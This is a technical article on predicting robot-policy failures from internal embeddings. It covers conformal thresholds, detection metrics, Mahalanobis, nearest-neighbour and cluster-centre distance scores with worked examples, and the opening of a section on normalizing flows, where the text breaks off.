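# Predicting robot failure from a policy's internal embeddings: density, distance and probe scores

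## Robot policies, their embeddings and how a failure alarm is judged

Runtime failure prediction means raising an alarm while a robot is still attempting a task, early enough for it to stop, back up or ask a person for help. The robot runs a learned policy, a neural network that maps observations (camera images, joint readings, sometimes a written instruction) to actions. Engineers usually train the policy by imitation learning, in which people steer the robot through the task many times and the network learns to reproduce what they did. The policy tends to behave unpredictably in situations these demonstrations don't cover. According to *SAFE* (2025), a paper on failure detection, large policies of that period reached success rates of 80 to 90% on tasks from their training and 30 to 60% on new ones. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) still list changed lighting, new textures and rare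 combinations of objects among the things that can make a good policy fail, in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*.

As a policy turns an image into an action, it computes long vectors of intermediate activations, called its embeddings. A detector can read these vectors with almost no extra computation, since the policy computes them anyway, and turn them into a running score that should rise when the attempt is going wrong. Producing such a score is much easier than knowing that it tracks failure and not just novelty or elapsed time.

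### One control step

PushT is a simulated test in which a robot pushes a flat T-shaped block onto a target outline. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses a PushT policy with a typical control step. An encoder built on a standard image network turns a camera image and the robot's position into an embedding of 64 numbers. A second network, the decoder, uses the embedding to produce 16 future actions at once. The robot executes the first eight, then takes a new image and repeats the cycle.

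Those 16 actions are an action chunk. The scheme goes back to *Diffusion Policy* (2023), which gave separate names to the number of past observations the policy reads, the number of actions it predicts and the number it executes. Executing only the first part of each chunk keeps the robot responsive to what happens in front of it, as *Horizon-Coupled Obstacle Guidance for Relative-Action Diffusion Policies* (2026) explains. Chunks from consecutive control steps overlap, so the policy makes two separate predictions for the same moments, and a detector can compare them. On a robot arm, a single action is usually seven numbers: three for the position of the gripper, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it.

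Three kinds of decoder are common. A diffusion decoder starts from a chunk of random noise and removes a little of the noise at a time, guided by the embedding; the PushT policy does this in 100 steps. A flow-matching decoder also turns noise into actions, but along a straighter path. During training, the software blends a demonstrated chunk A⁰ with a noise chunk A¹ to get (1 − s)A⁰ + sA¹, for a random s between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict A⁰ − A¹, the direction from the noise to the demonstration. At run time, the decoder starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in small steps, 16 of them in the block-sorting and block-stacking policies of Römer and colleagues. A token decoder, like a language model, outputs discrete symbols, each with a probability, and a conversion step turns these symbols into continuous motion.

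All three can give different action chunks for the same observation, and often they should. People approached the T from several sides in the demonstrations, so a policy that has learned this will sometimes go left and sometimes right. Disagreement among sampled actions is therefore weaker evidence of trouble than it first appears.

Policies differ in what goes into the embedding. In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) join the image features to readings of the robot's own state, and train the encoder together with the rest of the policy. The resulting vector has 274 entries for a simulated arm placing a square nut on a peg, and 6,732 for a real two-armed robot that rights a fallen cup and wipes up the spill. With so many dimensions, it is hard to judge what counts as unusual, particularly from a few dozen rollouts (recorded attempts, each labeled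 as a success or failure).

### Vision-language-action models

Each policy above performs one task. A vision-language-action model (VLA) follows written instructions and can perform many. Engineers build one by taking a vision-language model, pretrained on images and text, and training it further on robot demonstrations. *π₀* (2024) introduced a VLA in which image encoders map camera images into the same vector space as the words of the instruction, and a large transformer, the backbone, processes both together. A smaller network, the action expert, has 300 million of the model's 3.3 billion parameters and generates the action chunk by flow matching. OpenVLA and π₀-FAST, two other VLAs that recur in the failure-detection literature, use token decoders instead.

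The policies also differ in chunk size, the number of actions they predict at once. In *FailureSpot* (2026), π₀ predicts 50 actions and π₀-FAST predicts 10, and both execute five before predicting again. OpenVLA predicts and executes one action at a time, so it has no overlapping chunks to compare.

In a small policy, the embedding is clearly the vector that passes from encoder to decoder. A VLA has many layers, and each layer holds one vector per token, where a token is a word fragment, an image patch or a slot for an action. Getting a single embedding therefore requires choosing a layer and combining its vectors. *SAFE* uses the last layer, just before the model converts its activations into tokens or motion. For π₀ this gives a vector for every action in the chunk at every step of the flow-matching procedure, and the detector keeps the first, the last, the average, or the first and last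 joined end to end, whichever works best on validation rollouts. Podolinsky and colleagues instead use the backbone, taking layer 18 of π₀.₅, a successor of π₀, and layer 16 of GR00T-N1.7, a VLA from NVIDIA. They average the vectors for each of three inputs (a scene camera, a wrist camera and the instruction) and join the three averages of 2,048 numbers into one embedding of 6,144. These backbone vectors summarise the scene and the instruction, while the action-expert vectors that *SAFE* takes from π₀ also carry information about the motion the model is generating.

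### A score and a threshold

Almost every detector splits into two parts. The first computes a failure score sₜ at each control step t, higher when failure looks more likely. The score does not have to be a probability. It can be a distance, an error or a count. The second part is a threshold h, and the detector raises its alarm at the first step where the score reaches it:

t_det = min { t : sₜ ≥ h }

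If the score stays below the threshold h throughout, the rollout ends without an alarm. FAIL-Detect, the system of Xu and colleagues, explicitly separates scoring from thresholding and applies one thresholding procedure to a range of scores.

Some detectors use only the current step's score, and others smooth it over several steps. Römer and colleagues sum the scores in a sliding window of recent steps, reasoning that a policy can often recover from one odd image but seldom from a long series of them. In their tests, deciding on single steps raised false alarms on most successful rollouts.

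### Setting the threshold from successes alone

Failed rollouts are awkward to collect, so the standard way to choose h uses only successful ones. It relies on conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns any score into a decision rule with a known error rate, whatever the score's distribution. In its simplest form the recipe is short. Run the policy until M successful rollouts are in hand. For each, note the highest score it reached at any step. Sort these M peaks, choose a tolerable false-alarm rate δ, and set the threshold at the k-th smallest peak, where

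k = ⌈(M + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 successful rollouts and a 5% target, k = 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest of the 19 peaks.

This works for any exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information. Suppose a twentieth successful rollout comes from the same source as the other 19, so that the twenty are exchangeable. Its peak is then as likely as any other to be the highest, so it has a one in twenty chance of exceeding the previous 19, which it must do to raise a false alarm.

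Small samples limit how low the target can be set. With 18 rollouts and the same 5% target, the threshold would have to be the nineteenth smallest of 18 peaks, which does not exist, so no finite threshold provides the guarantee. Römer and colleagues had ten calibration rollouts for each of their two real-robot tasks, which by the same formula is enough for a target of 10% but not 5%.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and any particular 19 rollouts might happen to have low peaks. For a continuous score, the chance that the resulting threshold has a true false-alarm rate above 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or about 38%. Podolinsky and colleagues found that a constant conformal threshold met its false-alarm target in only 57 to 71% of their simulated runs, even on the tasks used for calibration, but some of these misses are to be expected from this variation between calibration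 sets.

A constant threshold has a practical weakness as well. Scores drift over a rollout, often starting low and climbing during delicate phases such as a grasp, so a level high enough for the grasp may be far too lenient at the start. The usual remedy is a time-varying band. The calibration successes go into two groups. The first group supplies the average score μ(t) at every step. For each rollout in the second group, one finds its largest deviation from μ(t) at any step, after dividing by a width function w(t) that may let the band be broader where successful scores naturally vary more. The value c that a share 1 − δ of these deviations stay below then fixes the threshold:

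h(t) = μ(t) + c · w(t)

Because c comes from the worst deviation over a whole rollout, the false-alarm limit applies to the whole rollout. A simpler variant takes a separate quantile at each step. It is more sensitive but does not guarantee that limit, since a successful rollout then has many chances to cross a threshold.

The choice of threshold rule can affect the results as much as the choice of score. Römer and colleagues applied all three rules to one detector. The constant threshold caught 59% of failures and left 87% of successes undisturbed. The band caught 72% and left 84% undisturbed, and the step-by-step quantile caught 91% and left 65% undisturbed. When two scores are compared under different threshold rules, most of the difference between them may therefore come from the rules.

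None of the three rules can guarantee anything about missed failures, because their calculations include no failures. A detector whose score never changed would meet the false-alarm guarantee without catching any failures. Podolinsky and colleagues get a two-sided guarantee by adding failed rollouts to the calibration set and searching for thresholds that meet both a limit on false alarms and a minimum for early detections. Depending on the target, their procedure finds no acceptable threshold in 4 to 7 of 14 runs and abstains. Abstaining is arguably more honest than setting a threshold without that guarantee, but it leaves the robot without a certified alarm.

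The other weak point is exchangeability, which fails when the robot meets a new task or a changed room, which is when people most want an alarm. *SAFE* calibrates on some tasks and tests on others, and its false alarm rate exceeded the chosen rate on three of its five benchmarks. Xu and colleagues calibrated on ordinary conditions, then gave their real robots a crumpled towel or one of an unfamiliar colour. With some scores, the detector flagged nearly every rollout, including successful ones.

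### Measuring an alarm on ten rollouts

Suppose a detector with a threshold of 0.60 watches ten rollouts, none of which may last longer than 40 steps. The numbers are invented.

| Rollout | Outcome | Highest score | First step at or above 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | failed | 0.95 | 10 |
| B | failed | 0.80 | 20 |
| C | failed | 0.70 | 30 |
| D | failed | 0.40 | never |
| E | succeeded | 0.75 | 15 |
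| F | succeeded | 0.55 | never |
| G | succeeded | 0.50 | never |
| H | succeeded | 0.35 | never |
| I | succeeded | 0.30 | never |
| J | succeeded | 0.20 | never |

The detection rate, or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of failed rollouts that raise an alarm, here three of four, or 75%. The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of successful rollouts that raise an alarm, here one of six, or about 17%. The true negative rate (TNR) is one minus the false-alarm rate, here about 83%.

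Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the true negative rate, (0.75 + 0.83) / 2 = 0.79. Ordinary accuracy is almost the same here, at eight correct out of ten, but when failures are rare, a detector can score well on it while missing most of them. If 90 of 100 rollouts succeed, a detector that never raises an alarm has an ordinary accuracy of 0.90 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

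Unlike all these figures, AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a random failed rollout has a higher score than a random successful one, and *SAFE* computes it from the peak score of each rollout. The four failures and six successes in the table form 24 pairs. A and B outscore all six successes, C outscores five and D outscores three, so the failure has the higher score in 20 of the 24 pairs, an AUROC of 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC is good for comparing scores, but a high value does not mean that anyone has found a threshold that works in practice.

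Normalized detection time is the step of the first alarm divided by the maximum length, so A, B and C have 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75. Papers differ on how to treat D, the missed failure. Römer and colleagues average over caught failures only, which gives 0.50, while *SAFE* counts a missed failure as 1, which gives 0.63. With either method, detection time means little by itself. On a task in which a mobile robot pushes a chair under a table, one of the detectors that Römer and colleagues tested had a detection time of 0.00 and caught every failure, but it also flagged every success.

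Time-weighted accuracy combines speed and correctness in one score. It is balanced accuracy, except that a caught failure scores one minus its detection time instead of a full point. The three caught failures score 0.75, 0.50 and 0.25, and D scores 0, for an average of 0.375. Averaging that with the true negative rate of 0.83 gives 0.60. Römer and colleagues introduced the measure as "timestep-wise accuracy"; the name used here comes from *EgoOddball* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026). *EgoOddball* also shows that successful rollouts often end sooner than failed ones, so elapsed time alone can produce a high balanced accuracy. Time-weighted accuracy is harder to inflate. A detector scores only 0.5 if it flags every rollout at the first step, never flags any, or sorts them perfectly but only at the last step.

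An alarm that comes early in the rollout can still come after the failure. If the robot in rollout C dropped its object at step 25, for example, the alarm at step 30 came too late. Podolinsky and colleagues mark the failure time in every failed rollout, defined as when the mistake becomes apparent or a person would take over, and count only alarms at or before that time. If the alarms in A and B were in time, the early detection rate in the table is two of four.

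An operator will probably also want to know how likely a real failure is when the alarm sounds. That depends on how often the robot fails. If it fails in 10% of attempts, and the detector still flags 75% of failures and 17% of successes, then 7.5% of all attempts are failures with an alarm and about 15% are successes with one, so about two in three alarms are false.

### What a score can draw on

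Detectors take their evidence from what goes into the policy, from what comes out, or from a record of past failures.

The input-side signals are the observations and, most importantly, the embeddings. An embedding-based score typically compares the current vector with vectors from demonstrations or successful rollouts. It may measure the current vector's distance from them, estimate how probable it is among them, or test how poorly a network trained on them performs on it. The assumption is that a robot about to fail is in a state unlike those that led to success.

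Output-based scores look at the actions. Three of them recur often:

- Token entropy is the uncertainty in the probabilities that a token decoder assigns to its next symbol, averaged over the symbols or taken at its highest. π₀ emits no action tokens, so this score does not apply to it.
- Spread among sampled actions measures how much several chunks drawn for the same observation differ. One version is their total variance; another, action-chunk entropy, sorts the sampled positions into bins and measures how evenly they fill them, so that two tight clusters (go left, go right) count as less uncertain than a shapeless cloud.
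- Agreement between successive chunks compares two predictions for the same moments. In PushT, the chunk predicted at time 0 covers actions 0 to 15 and the next covers 8 to 23, so the detector compares the two versions of actions 8 to 15. The best-known form, STAC, compares whole batches of sampled chunks.

A detector can also use labelled failures, a third kind of evidence that can be combined with either of the first two. *SAFE* trains a small classifier, called a supervised probe, on embeddings from both successful and failed rollouts. Römer and colleagues defend success-only detectors, which use no failures, on the grounds that provoking failures endangers the robot and its surroundings and that there are too many ways to fail to collect them all. The danger matters less in simulation, and labelling has become cheap. Podolinsky and colleagues had a commercial AI model label their videos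 for about one cent per failed episode. On real hardware, the robot still has to be allowed to fail, and *SAFE* needed 30 failures and 30 successes for each of 13 tasks.

Some detectors combine a score from the policy's embeddings with a measure of its output actions. Römer and colleagues' detector raises an alarm only when an embedding-based score and action-chunk entropy both exceed their thresholds. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a distance computed on a VLA's last layer with the agreement between successive action chunks, and uses no failure data.

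## Distance scores: Mahalanobis, nearest neighbour and cluster centres

The simplest embedding-based scores measure how far the current embedding is from the embeddings of successful attempts. An engineer runs the encoder over demonstrations or successful rollouts and stores either the vectors or a short statistical summary of them. At each control step, the detector computes one distance. This method needs no failed rollouts or extra neural network. The hard part is deciding what counts as far, because the embeddings of successful attempts vary a lot in some directions and barely at all in others.

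### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance deals with this by measuring each deviation against the spread of the reference data in the same direction. It needs two statistics of the reference embeddings z₁ to z_N. One is their mean μ. The other is their covariance matrix C, the average of (zᵢ − μ)(zᵢ − μ)ᵀ. Its diagonal holds the variance of each entry, and the other cells hold numbers for how each pair of entries varies together. The score of a new embedding z is

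d²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (z − μ)

Some papers report d² and others its square root, which makes no difference to the ranking of single steps.

Suppose the embeddings have only two entries, which vary independently around a mean of (0, 0) with variances of 4 and 0.04. The point (2, 0) is at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean, and (0, 1) is at a distance of 1. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 1²/0.04 = 25. Although (0, 1) is nearer in Euclidean distance, it is five standard deviations from the mean in a direction where good rollouts vary little, while (2, 0) is only one standard deviation away.

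The off-diagonal entries of the covariance matrix also affect the distance. Suppose two variables have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, as with two joints that nearly always bend together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are about 1 and 20. The second point scores higher because its combination of values is unusual, even though each value is ordinary by itself.

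Dividing by small variances is also the method's weak point, because a variance of 0.04 may just reflect a small sample. The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to every variance, which replaces C with C + λI, where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0.1, the score of (2, 0) barely changes, from 1 to 0.98, but the score of (0, 1) drops from 25 to 1/0.14, or about 7. This regularization makes the score more stable, but also less sensitive in the low-variance directions where the method had its advantage. As λ grows, the ranking approaches that of plain Euclidean distance. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) adds the term when the covariance is ill-conditioned, meaning that some variances are so close to zero that the inverse is numerically unreliable. A sensible λ depends on the scale of the embeddings, so a value that works for one encoder may be far too large for another.

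### Nearest neighbours and cluster centres

A nearest-neighbour score has no mean and no covariance. The detector stores every reference embedding, finds the k that are closest to the current one, and averages the distances:

s(z) = (1/k) · (‖z − z₍₁₎‖ + … + ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖)

where z₍₁₎ is the closest stored vector, z₍₂₎ the next closest, and so on. With k = 1, a single odd moment in the demonstrations, say a hesitation by the person steering, is enough to make a similar moment at run time look normal. A larger k dampens this. *SAFE* tried k of 1, 5 and 10, and also tried adding up the distances over the rollout instead of using each step's value alone. Such a sum can only grow as the rollout goes on.

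The same procedure works with cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors and ignores their length. The vectors (1, 0) and (3, 0) have a Euclidean distance of 2 but a cosine distance of 0, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a Euclidean distance of 1.41 and a cosine distance of 1. Cosine distance makes sense if an embedding's direction carries its content and its length is mostly incidental. Whether that holds depends on the encoder, and *SAFE* treated the metric as another option to test.

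Nearest-neighbour scores can adapt to a reference set of any shape, including a curved or disconnected one, but they weight every direction equally. In the first example above, a detector with a dense reference set around the mean would have to distinguish a deviation of 1 in the narrow direction from ordinary deviations of 2 in the wide one.

Cluster centres are a cheaper approximation. Xu and colleagues adapted a method that Liu and colleagues had developed for spotting unfamiliar states during robot execution. It has four steps:

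1. Run principal component analysis (PCA) on the reference embeddings, to find the few directions in which they vary most, and keep only the coordinates along those directions.
2. Run k-means clustering, which places a chosen number of centres so that the reference points are close to their nearest centre. Xu and colleagues use 64.
3. At run time, project the new embedding onto the same directions.
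4. Use the Euclidean distance to the nearest of the 64 centres as the score.

The PCA step keeps the directions of large variance and drops those of small variance, which Mahalanobis distance weights most heavily. If PCA reduces the two-entry example to one dimension, it keeps the direction with variance 4 and projects the point (0, 1) onto the mean, so the point's score falls from 25 to zero.

This may partly explain why the method did poorly in simulation for Xu and colleagues. In 16 comparisons on two accuracy measures, PCA with k-means ranked in the top three only three times and never first. On real robots, with 50 rollouts per setting, it ranked in the top three in seven of 12 comparisons and first in one. Xu and colleagues conclude that learned scores beat those computed without learning, but they tested neither Mahalanobis distance nor nearest neighbours. Their evidence on distance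 scores therefore covers only the version that discards the most information.

### From image classifiers to game-playing policies

Mittag and colleagues note that the use of Mahalanobis distance on neural networks' internal features is usually traced to a 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues on image classifiers. Lee and colleagues wanted to recognise images unlike anything in the training set, which a classifier may still label confidently. They fitted one Gaussian distribution per class to the network's features, with a single covariance matrix shared by all classes, and measured the distance from a new image to the nearest class.

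Their argument for why Gaussians might fit starts with features f that are Gaussian within each class c, with class means μ_c and a shared covariance C. The log-probability of f under class c contains the terms −½fᵀC⁻¹f, μ_cᵀC⁻¹f and −½μ_cᵀC⁻¹μ_c. The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when one compares classes. The remaining terms are linear in f, like the last layer of an ordinary classifier. This doesn't show that a classifier's features are Gaussian, because a linear classifier can also work well on features that are far from Gaussian.

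Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) applied the method to policies that learn Atari games by trial and error in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Such a policy chooses among a fixed set of joystick actions, so it resembles a classifier with one class per action. They took the features just before the last layer, reduced them with PCA, and fitted a separate Gaussian for each action. Each Gaussian had its own covariance because work after the original method had found a shared covariance implausible. The score is the smallest squared distance to any action's Gaussian.

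Theory also gives a threshold for the Mahalanobis distance. If the features are Gaussian, the squared distance to the right class follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are dimensions. For example, with 50 dimensions and a target of 5% false alarms per state, the threshold is 67.5. The smallest distance over all actions can't be larger than the distance to the right one, so using it as the score would keep the false-alarm rate at 5% or less. Unlike a conformal threshold, this one is only valid if the Gaussian assumption holds, and it limits false alarms per state rather than per episode.

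Another change handles reference data that already contains bad states. A few extreme points can pull the mean towards them and inflate the covariance, so that similar points later look normal. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the minimum covariance determinant, a robust estimator that searches for the subset of a fixed size whose covariance has the smallest determinant, then computes the mean and covariance from that subset alone. They tested against random noise, adversarial changes computed to make the policy choose its worst action, and images from other games. When some of the fitting data was contaminated, the robust version did at least as well as the plain one.

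Swapping in a frame from another game is a far cruder change than slightly misplacing a gripper, so success on Atari is weak evidence that the score can detect subtle failures. The theoretical argument also doesn't carry over from games to robot arms, because it relies on a linear classifier to infer that the features are Gaussian. A flow-matching or diffusion policy outputs continuous motion and has no classes, so it has no such classifier, and the score has to be justified empirically on robots.

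### The last-layer score in VLA-FAIL

*VLA-FAIL* applies the idea to the features just before the final layer of a VLA's action expert, with one vector for each action in the chunk. Unlike a classifier, a flow-matching action expert computes its features from both the observation and the noisy action chunk it is denoising. Two passes over the same image therefore give different features, and a distance computed from them would partly measure the random noise unless the method accounts for it.

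The solution is to draw one noise chunk at random and reuse it for every observation. The detector reads the features at the start of denoising, when the chunk is still pure noise. Pure noise has the same distribution whatever the camera shows, so the chosen chunk is a plausible input for every observation. Later in denoising, the partly denoised chunk depends on the scene, so reusing one chunk across scenes would itself create unfamiliar inputs.

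After fine-tuning, the preparation is a single pass over the training data:

1. Feed every training observation to the model together with the fixed noise chunk, and record the feature vector at each position in the chunk.
2. For each position separately, compute a mean and a covariance matrix, which in *VLA-FAIL*'s tests worked better than pooling all positions.
3. Add a small λ to the diagonal of each covariance matrix and invert it.

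At run time, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance at every position and takes the largest:

s_t = max over positions j of (f_j − μ_j)ᵀ (C_j + λI)⁻¹ (f_j − μ_j)

Taking the maximum lets a single unusual position raise an alarm. In a chunk of 50 actions, if 49 positions have a score of 100 and one has 500, the maximum is 500, but the average is only 108. The score needs no smoothing over time. The detector uses a constant conformal threshold because a time-varying band is poorly suited to tasks whose length varies a lot, such as a drawer task in *VLA-FAIL*'s tests.

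Some evidence suggests that fixing the noise matters. A different novelty score, computed from the same kind of features on π₀.₅, had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.73 with the fixed noise, but 0.49 with random noise and features from every step of the procedure. This area summarises, over all thresholds, the share of alarms that are correct and the share of failures caught. Both the noise and the set of steps changed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop comes from the noise.

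Most of the computing time comes before deployment. On a task of stacking T-shaped blocks, extracting the features took 60 minutes for π₀.₅ and 67 minutes for X-VLA, a smaller VLA with 0.9 billion parameters, on one high-end consumer graphics card. Computing the statistics took another three minutes. Two learned novelty scores on the same features took 153 and 183 minutes to prepare in total and were no better on average when judged on precision and speed together. The result of Xu and colleagues therefore seems to apply more to PCA with k-means than to distance scores in general.

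The whole detector, including the check on successive action chunks, lengthens a policy call from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA and from 77 to 78 milliseconds for π₀.₅. It increases memory use by less than half a percent. The extra pass with the fixed noise can run in parallel with the generation of the real actions. Starting the real actions from the fixed noise removes the extra pass, but the policy then always produces the same actions for the same observation, so this is only suitable when they don't need to vary.

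The preparation requires the fine-tuning data, which a company that receives a finished model may not have. The score also stays low when features and actions both look normal, such as when a robot smoothly stops or carries out the wrong instruction.

### A robot scooping rice

*Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Moletta, Welle and colleagues, 2025) shows how the Mahalanobis distance changes during a real failure. A person watches a robot run a diffusion policy and presses a trigger on a virtual-reality controller when the robot is heading for trouble, then steers it back to a good state and lets go. The system records the correction, along with the moments just before it, as a new demonstration for retraining. The person alone decides when to take over. Moletta and colleagues computed Mahalanobis distances afterwards to see whether they could help with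 that decision.

The embedding combines two image vectors of 512 numbers and two pose vectors of 16, for a total of 1,056 entries. Moletta and colleagues estimate the mean and covariance from the training demonstrations with the same robust estimator Zhang and colleagues used. The task is to move as much rice as possible from one bowl to another in 45 seconds. A policy trained on 20 demonstrations moved 4 grams on average, one trained on 60 moved 41 grams, and one trained on 20 demonstrations and 40 corrections moved 49 grams.

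In one trial, the weakest policy starts with the highest distance and peaks at about 160 after some 25 seconds, when the spoon moves outside the target bowl and the robot gets stuck. The two better policies start at around 40 and stay much lower throughout. These distances are not squared. Gaussian data in 1,056 dimensions would typically have a distance of about 32 (√1056), so 40 is close to normal and 160 is far above it.

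In the same trial, the distance would also have raised false alarms. It peaks near the end for both good policies, probably because the robot stopped abruptly and the camera shook. When a robot gets stuck, the image stops changing and so does the distance, so an alarm depends on whether the distance was already high. It also does not separate the two good policies, even though one moved a fifth more rice. Moletta and colleagues take the distance as a sign of critical states rather than a predictor of final performance, which seems right, although they report no detection or false-alarm rates.

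### Several clusters under one Gaussian

A single mean and covariance describe one elliptical cloud, but people demonstrate most tasks in more than one way. For example, an embedding might have one entry, with half the demonstrations clustered around −5 (the robot goes left around an obstacle) and half around +5 (it goes right). If each cluster has a variance of 1, a single Gaussian fitted to both has a mean of 0 and a variance of 26. No demonstration comes near 0, and the robot would hit the obstacle there, yet that point gets a score of 0, the lowest possible. The centres of the two correct routes score higher, at 25/26.

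If the split is uneven, good behaviour can also get a high score. With 95% of the demonstrations on the left and 5% on the right, the mean is −4.5 and the variance is 5.75. The correct but rarer route on the right then scores 15.7, while the collision at 0 scores only 3.5.

A mixture of Gaussians avoids this by fitting several clouds, each with its own mean μ_k and covariance C_k, and scoring a new point by its distance to the nearest:

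d²(z) = min over k of (z − μ_k)ᵀ C_k⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

With one component on each side, both routes in the example score 0 and the collision scores 25.

In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) use such a mixture on a humanoid robot that restocks bags of crisps in a replica supermarket. The policy is a version of GR00T, and the embeddings come from the part that encodes the robot's body state (17 numbers for the arms, hands and waist). The tool labels each state as familiar, mildly unfamiliar or strongly unfamiliar, with limits taken from the distances in the training data. It also reports how unusual each joint is by itself, so an engineer can see which one is responsible for a high score.

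So far the tool has been used as a diagnostic. The robot's success rate rose from 32% to 42% after one round of retraining on its own experience, then fell to 22% after a second. The distances showed that the retrained policies had drifted into states that were rare in the human demonstrations, which fits the explanation that the robot's own attempts had come to dominate its training data. Sala Sisó and colleagues suggest that the distances could also be used to request human help during operation, but they don't report testing this. With an encoder that receives data only about the robot's body, the score may not change if a bag slips out of the hand and the arm carries on as usual.

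With more components, each covariance matrix is estimated from fewer points, and a component that fits a handful of odd demonstrations makes similar oddities look normal. The number of components is also hard to choose without failed rollouts.

### Few samples in many dimensions

A covariance matrix computed from N vectors can have non-zero variance in at most N − 1 directions. With 6,144 dimensions, fewer than 6,145 samples leave some directions with zero variance, so the matrix can't be inverted. Adding λ to the diagonal makes it invertible, but λ alone then sets the weight of those directions. If λ is 0.0001, a deviation of 0.1 in one of them adds 0.01/0.0001 = 100 to the score. A different λ would give a different score, and the samples provide no basis for choosing between them.

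Having somewhat more samples than dimensions is still not enough. The average squared Mahalanobis distance of the vectors used for the fit is always close to the number of dimensions, because the covariance is computed from those same vectors. New vectors from the same source have a larger average squared distance. For Gaussian data, it is about twice as large when there are twice as many independent samples as dimensions, and about 11% larger when there are ten times as many samples as dimensions. A threshold taken from the fitting data would then flag ordinary rollouts, so it is better to calibrate on separate ones.

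Robot data makes this worse because neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so thousands of frames may contain only a few dozen independent situations. The effect could account for part of the rice-scooping result. The policy with the highest distances also had the fewest demonstrations, about five minutes' worth, and its distance was the highest from the start of the trial, before anything had gone wrong. Each policy also has its own encoder and covariance, so distances from different policies aren't strictly on the same scale.

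Reducing the dimensions with PCA stabilises the covariance estimate but discards the directions in which the embeddings vary least. Nearest-neighbour scores don't require inverting a covariance matrix, but in high dimensions the nearest and farthest stored vectors tend to lie at similar distances, so the scores differ less between normal and unusual steps.

### Mixed tasks

Distance scores are also harder to use with a VLA that performs many tasks, because if all the tasks share one reference set, an embedding looks normal whenever it resembles a good moment from any of them. A robot that has to pick up the mug but reaches smoothly for the bowl may look just like a good demonstration of the bowl task. Acting on the wrong object accounted for 37% of the failures that Podolinsky and colleagues recorded for GR00T on 218 tasks from LIBERO-X, a simulated benchmark. Whether a distance score can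 catch such mistakes depends on how strongly the instruction shapes the embedding. Separate statistics for each task would help, but they leave fewer samples for each covariance matrix and none for a new task.

Distance scores do worst on new tasks. Podolinsky and colleagues measured how many failures each score caught in time at false-alarm rates of up to 40%, on a scale where 100 is perfect and guessing gives about 20. Their distance scores also use failed rollouts, subtracting the distance to past failures from the distance to past successes. On tasks from the fitting data, Mahalanobis distance scored 71 and nearest neighbours 69. When they held out a whole type of skill, such as pushing buttons, the scores fell to 16 and 19. A new task moves the embeddings away from the reference data whether or not the robot succeeds, so the distance no longer carries much information about failure.

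### Memory and speed

Podolinsky and colleagues also measured the computing resources each distance needs on LIBERO-X, using embeddings of 6,144 numbers, one consumer GPU and four CPU threads.

| Score | Time to fit | Memory | Time per step, GPU | Time per step, CPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 15.2 s | 302 MB | 0.41 ms | 5.37 ms |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.4 s | 3,056 MB | 13.19 ms | 368.83 ms |
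| PCA with k-means | 39.9 s | 1.6 MB | 0.12 ms | 0.055 ms |

Memory use depends on what each method stores. The Mahalanobis detector stores two matrices of 6,144 by 6,144 numbers, one for successes and one for failures. At four bytes per number, each matrix takes 151 MB. A detector that uses only successes would need half as much memory. The nearest-neighbour score stores the embedding from every training step, and its 3,056 MB is enough for about 124,000 embeddings. PCA with k-means stores the equivalent of about 65 full-length vectors.

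In this benchmark, each policy call takes 54 milliseconds, and the robot then executes eight actions in 400 milliseconds before the next call. Mahalanobis distance and PCA with k-means run well within those 400 milliseconds, even without a graphics card. A nearest-neighbour search adds about a quarter to the policy call's time on the graphics card, but takes nearly the whole 400 milliseconds on the processor. The real robot in the same study calls its policy every 120 milliseconds, so searching that many embeddings on the processor would be too slow.

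Nearest-neighbour search needs more time and memory with every added demonstration, while the size of a covariance matrix depends only on the length of the embedding, growing with its square. The rice-scooping policy's embedding has 1,056 numbers, so a single matrix takes less than 5 MB.

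## Density models: normalizing flows and flow matching on embeddings of successful runs

A density model learns the shape of the distribution of successful embeddings from the data, whereas fitting a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians requires choosing that shape in advance. For any new embedding, the model returns a probability density, which should be high where successful embeddings are common and low where they are rare, so low density can serve as a warning. A normalizing flow is a neural network that computes this density indirectly, by transforming the distribution of embeddings into a standard Gaussian (mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations), whose density has a simple formula.

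### The change-of-variables formula

Call the embedding x and the flow g, so that z = g(x) is the noise vector that corresponds to x. The flow has to be invertible, with exactly one noise vector for each embedding and the other way round. The density of x is then

p(x) = p_Z(g(x)) · |det ∂g/∂x|

where p_Z is the density of the standard Gaussian. The second factor, the size of the Jacobian determinant, is the amount by which g expands or shrinks a small volume around x. It keeps the total probability at 1.

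For Gaussian data with a mean of 5 and a variance of 4, the flow subtracts 5 and divides by 2. It maps 11 to 3, where the standard Gaussian has a density of 0.0044. Since the flow halves all lengths, the density at 11 is half of that, 0.0022.

With long vectors the determinant of an arbitrary network is expensive to compute. RealNVP and Glow, two well-known flows for images, avoid the cost by stacking coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into two halves, copies the first half x_a unchanged, and transforms the second entry by entry:

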